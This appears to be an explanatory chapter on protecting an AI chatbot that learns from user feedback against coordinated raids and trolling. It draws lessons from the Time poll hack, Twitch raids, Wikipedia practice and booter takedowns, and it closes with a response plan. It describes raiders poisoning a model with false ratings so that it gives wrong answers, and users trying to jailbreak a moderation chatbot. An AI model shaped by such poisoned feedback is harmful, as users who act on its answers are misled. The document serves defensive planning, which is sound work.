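A rate limit has to cover everything an account does. *Time* magazine's poll allowed one vote per candidate every 13 seconds, so the raiders' programs used the wait to vote down moot's rivals. Limits also fail when accounts are free or attackers can route their votes through many internet addresses. In *20th April 2009*, the programmer Simon Willison (2009) challenged anyone to design an anonymous online poll that could withstand such methods.

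The right age limit is hard to choose. On Twitch, about a quarter of the raiding accounts were less than two days old when they first appeared, so a two-day minimum would have stopped only that quarter. Only 3% were several weeks old, but attackers who know about a longer limit can create accounts in advance. (Han and colleagues could look up very few of the accounts, because Twitch had already disabled the rest, so these shares are uncertain.)

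A delay before the model learns from feedback would have outlasted the raid on Google's tools, but not the main part of the Time raid. It also gives staff time to compare the ratings with threads on other sites. Reports of dangerous answers should go to a person immediately, even if the model can't learn from them for a week.

Hiding the effect of votes keeps raiders from seeing whether they are succeeding. The Time raiders could keep 21 names in order only because they could see the current ratings. They also got discouraged when they thought they might run out of time. The fairest way to hide the effect is to release all changes together, say once a week, so that no contributor can tell what their own vote did.

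Quiet reversal means undoing the damage without drawing attention to the person who caused it. Wikipedia's page on dealing with coordinated vandalism advises editors to restore the earlier version with a short, polite note. An AI company can do this easily only if it has recorded which account sent each contribution and when. Otherwise it has to restore an older version of the model and lose the honest contributions made since. Reversal doesn't always calm people down. The Time raiders became organised after the magazine deleted their votes and required a key.

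Bans work best when a replacement account is hard to get. Twitch disabled the raiders' accounts quickly, but almost 65% of those in the study appeared in only one channel, so most had already served their purpose. A seller who has spent a year building a respectable account loses much more from a ban.

Pausing learning protects the model from everything that arrives through the feedback channel, as long as the company keeps using the last clean version. The company should keep collecting feedback during the pause so it can recover the honest feedback later. But a pause doesn't remove false material from a shared memory or from web pages the system reads. A protester who wants to stop the company learning from its users will also count the pause as a success.

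### Secret penalties and lost newcomers

Some platforms let a banned user keep posting but hide the posts from everyone else. An AI company could similarly thank a troll for their ratings and then discard them. This wastes the troll's time without revealing that they need a new account.

A company that secretly ignores feedback from suspected saboteurs will sometimes do this to an honest person, who then spends months correcting a chatbot to no effect. They can't appeal against a penalty they don't know about. The company also loses its best way of discovering mistakes, because without complaints a filter may look accurate when it isn't. If people find out, they will have a real grievance against the company.

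A reasonable compromise is to state openly that the company doesn't use all feedback, and to let anyone ask whether it is using theirs. Staff can keep the exact signals secret, and can delay the answer for a few weeks if a raid is going on. Some trolls will learn from the answer that they need a new account, but a company that also limits new accounts can tolerate this.

Open penalties can be unfair too. Larry Sanger, who was Wikipedia's first administrator and threw out vandals himself, accepts that many blocks are justified. He objects to permanently blocking fairly decent contributors, some of whom then can't write on their own discussion page. A temporary ban with a way to appeal does less damage when the company is wrong, and most casual pranksters won't wait for it to end.

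Strict controls hurt newcomers most. One Twitch streamer told Han and colleagues that viewers who meet a barrier will go elsewhere, so protection against raids might limit a channel's growth. Yaris678 points out in *Deny automated recognition* that a warning about an old Wikipedia edit may reach the wrong person, because someone else may now share the vandal's IP address. Wikipedia's page on vandals versus trolls advises editors who suspect that someone doesn't know the rules to explain them personally instead of sending a standard warning.

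A minimum account age is least useful on launch day, when every account is new. An operator could instead accept everyone's feedback from the start, but hold newcomers' ratings and count them once the newcomers have used the product for a while.

### Does ignoring trolls work?

Wikipedia editors call ignoring trolls "denying recognition". In an essay, they argue that some vandals want infamy and that giving them special attention encourages more vandalism. In practice, editors revert the damage, block the account and say as little as possible. Wikipedia's long-term abuse page names only the worst and best-documented offenders, and repeats this principle. This advice comes from experienced people, but nobody has tested it by giving some vandals attention and denying it to others.

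The best-known evidence comes from *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014). The researchers studied 42 million comments on four news sites where readers could vote comments up or down. A program estimated the quality of each comment from its words alone. The researchers then paired people who had similar histories and had written equally good comments, but where one person's comment was received well and the other's badly.

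People who got a bad reception wrote worse comments afterwards and posted about 30% more often, compared with 20% more after a good reception. People who got no votes posted about 15% less and were the most likely to leave. The researchers therefore suggest that ignoring bad behaviour may work better than punishing it.

This is weaker support for ignoring trolls than it first appears. The study covers ordinary commenters, and a "bad" reception meant only that a comment was in the bottom quarter for its site. On the political site Breitbart, where readers approved of nearly everything, a comment with 95% positive votes could count as bad. A comment may also get no votes because few people are reading the thread, and its writer may leave for the same reason. The matching depends on a program whose quality scores agreed only modestly with people's judgements. Still, the result is a good reason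 not to show contributors a running count of negative ratings of their feedback.

A more recent trial tested the opposite approach, talking to offenders. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024 and invited people whose comments moderators had removed as toxic to discuss their behaviour with a chatbot. Of the 893 who agreed, some were in a control group that had no conversations, and the others had 553 in total.

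About 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, including attempts to jailbreak the chatbot. In the first round, the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment, and many found it condescending. For the second round, the researchers made it more casual and had it ask about online behaviour in general. Hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11%, and conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%.

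The new design may explain only part of the improvement. The researchers also changed the invitation, and the share of people who accepted fell from 20% to 9%. People who wanted an argument may have turned down the second invitation. The conversations did not significantly change how toxic people were over the following month in either round, compared with the control group. People who had been more toxic beforehand were also more likely to have hostile conversations with the chatbot.

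People who tried to troll the chatbot "quickly got bored and gave up", which may be the most useful finding for an operator. The chatbot never replied angrily, and nobody else was watching. A dull, polite reply may therefore discourage a troll about as well as silence does, and it still gives an answer to an honest person mistaken for a troll.

In a raid, the raiders provide much of the attention themselves. A Twitch developer told Han and colleagues that an early raid began with a few people shouting a racial slur over a streamer's voice chat. The streamer ended the broadcast and deleted the recording, and the raiders, having got a strong reaction, came back. A calmer response might have helped there, but it would have done little about the Time raiders, who were admiring their own charts, or about people driven by hatred. Some streamers endured raids that lasted for hours, and one received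 threats against her children. Streamers who are advised to ignore trolls still need help with raids and threats like these.

### Can warnings deter people?

Warnings have worked against attacks bought from "booter" services, which charge a few tens of dollars a month to knock someone offline by flooding their connection. Professional Security reports that customers are often gamers retaliating against other players, and that the largest service carried out 30,000 to 50,000 attacks a day.

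*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police action. The slides for the talk list three things that worked: widespread arrests and takedowns, the closure of the section of a hacking forum where services advertised, and the police's own advertising. *infrastructure and influence*, from the same research group, describes the advertising as carefully targeted messages to potential customers. A comparison over time can't completely rule out other causes, but it makes sense that the advertising would help, because someone who is only curious about an attack may give up after learning that it is a crime.

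An AI company could put a similar warning where people are about to misbehave. When an account sends its twentieth identical rating in a minute, the company could display a notice that it checks repeated ratings and may suspend the account. The warning has to be true, and it will be weaker than one from the police, since sending a false rating is seldom a crime.

Status may also make pranksters harder to deter. Daniel Thomas, one of the researchers, told Glasgow City of Science and Innovation that booting "is not a well-regarded practice", which makes the market easier to disrupt. Fooling a famous company's chatbot, however, can earn a prankster admiration, and sharing a warning letter from the company's lawyers could earn more.

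The research on booters also suggests concentrating on the few people who do the tedious work of keeping the tools running. In the Time raid, a dozen people supplied programs to a thousand. Closing the loophole that a shared program relies on stops it working for everyone who downloaded it, whereas banning the thousand leaves the program working. The effect may be temporary. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a later international operation against booters, which seized about 60 web domains. FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025) describes the result as "fast recovery, but lasting disruption".

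### The first hours

People can't react to a 16-second raid in time, so the first step has to be automatic. Suppose a channel normally gets 40 reports an hour. If they arrive independently, the number will typically vary by about √40 ≈ 6, so 100 in an hour would be very unusual. But real reports bunch together after an update or a news story, so the operator should set the threshold from its own records. It should also accept some false alarms, since pausing learning for a few hours does little harm.

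Streamers on Twitch had already prepared something similar. They built "panic buttons" that restricted the chat to subscribers and cleared the messages in one press, and Twitch released its own version, Shield Mode, in November 2022. An AI company could follow this plan:

1. In the first minutes, stop the system learning from feedback but keep collecting it. Save the current model, its memory and the logs.
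2. Within half an hour, have someone test whether the complaints are true. If they are, treat the problem as a fault in the product and end the alarm.
3. Within the first hour, ask more people for help than seem necessary, as Wikipedia advises. One person should look for the public call and any shared instructions while another closes the loophole they use.
4. Lower the limits for all accounts, and hold new accounts' ratings for later. Keep a separate route open for reports of dangerous answers, with a person reading them.
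5. From a new account, ask the questions that the raiders have been targeting. If the answers have changed, go back to the last clean version.
6. Sort the saved feedback once the burst is over, using the filters that suit the pattern. Restart learning on a copy, test it, and only then release it.

Han and colleagues found that volunteers produced useful tools within days, well before Twitch did, so a company facing a raid should also listen to users who are tracking it. The company should be careful about joining the raiders' chat rooms to report them, because when Twitch users tried this, the raiders tightened their security.

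What the company says in public should depend on who saw the damage. If no customer received a bad answer, it doesn't need to announce anything. If some did, they need to know which answers were wrong and what to do about it, even if the announcement pleases the raiders. For example:

"Between 2 pm and 4.30 pm today, our assistant gave some wrong answers about medicines after receiving false feedback. We have restored an earlier version. If you asked about a medicine during that time, please check the answer with a pharmacist. We will post an update at 9 am tomorrow."

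This statement doesn't name the forum, praise the raiders' ingenuity, explain a trick that still works or claim that the system is now secure. Once the company has fixed the fault, it can publish a fuller account that includes the number of honest users whose feedback it removed by mistake.

Time, by contrast, let the results of its raid stand. TIME (2009) declared moot the winner and said that its technical team had stopped several attempts to hack the vote, but the results still spelled out the raiders' message. Its managing editor added that "doubting the results is kind of the point" of an internet poll. A year later, according to The Mary Sue's *TIME Fondly Remembers How 4chan Hacked Last Year’s TIME 100*, the magazine remembered the prank fondly, and that year's poll had been mostly quiet. But Techdirt's *Hivemind Elects Dictator!* (2012) reports that 4chan later pushed Kim Jong-un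 to the top of another Time poll. Time could treat the raid lightly because hardly anyone relied on the results, whereas people may act on a chatbot's answers about their medicines.
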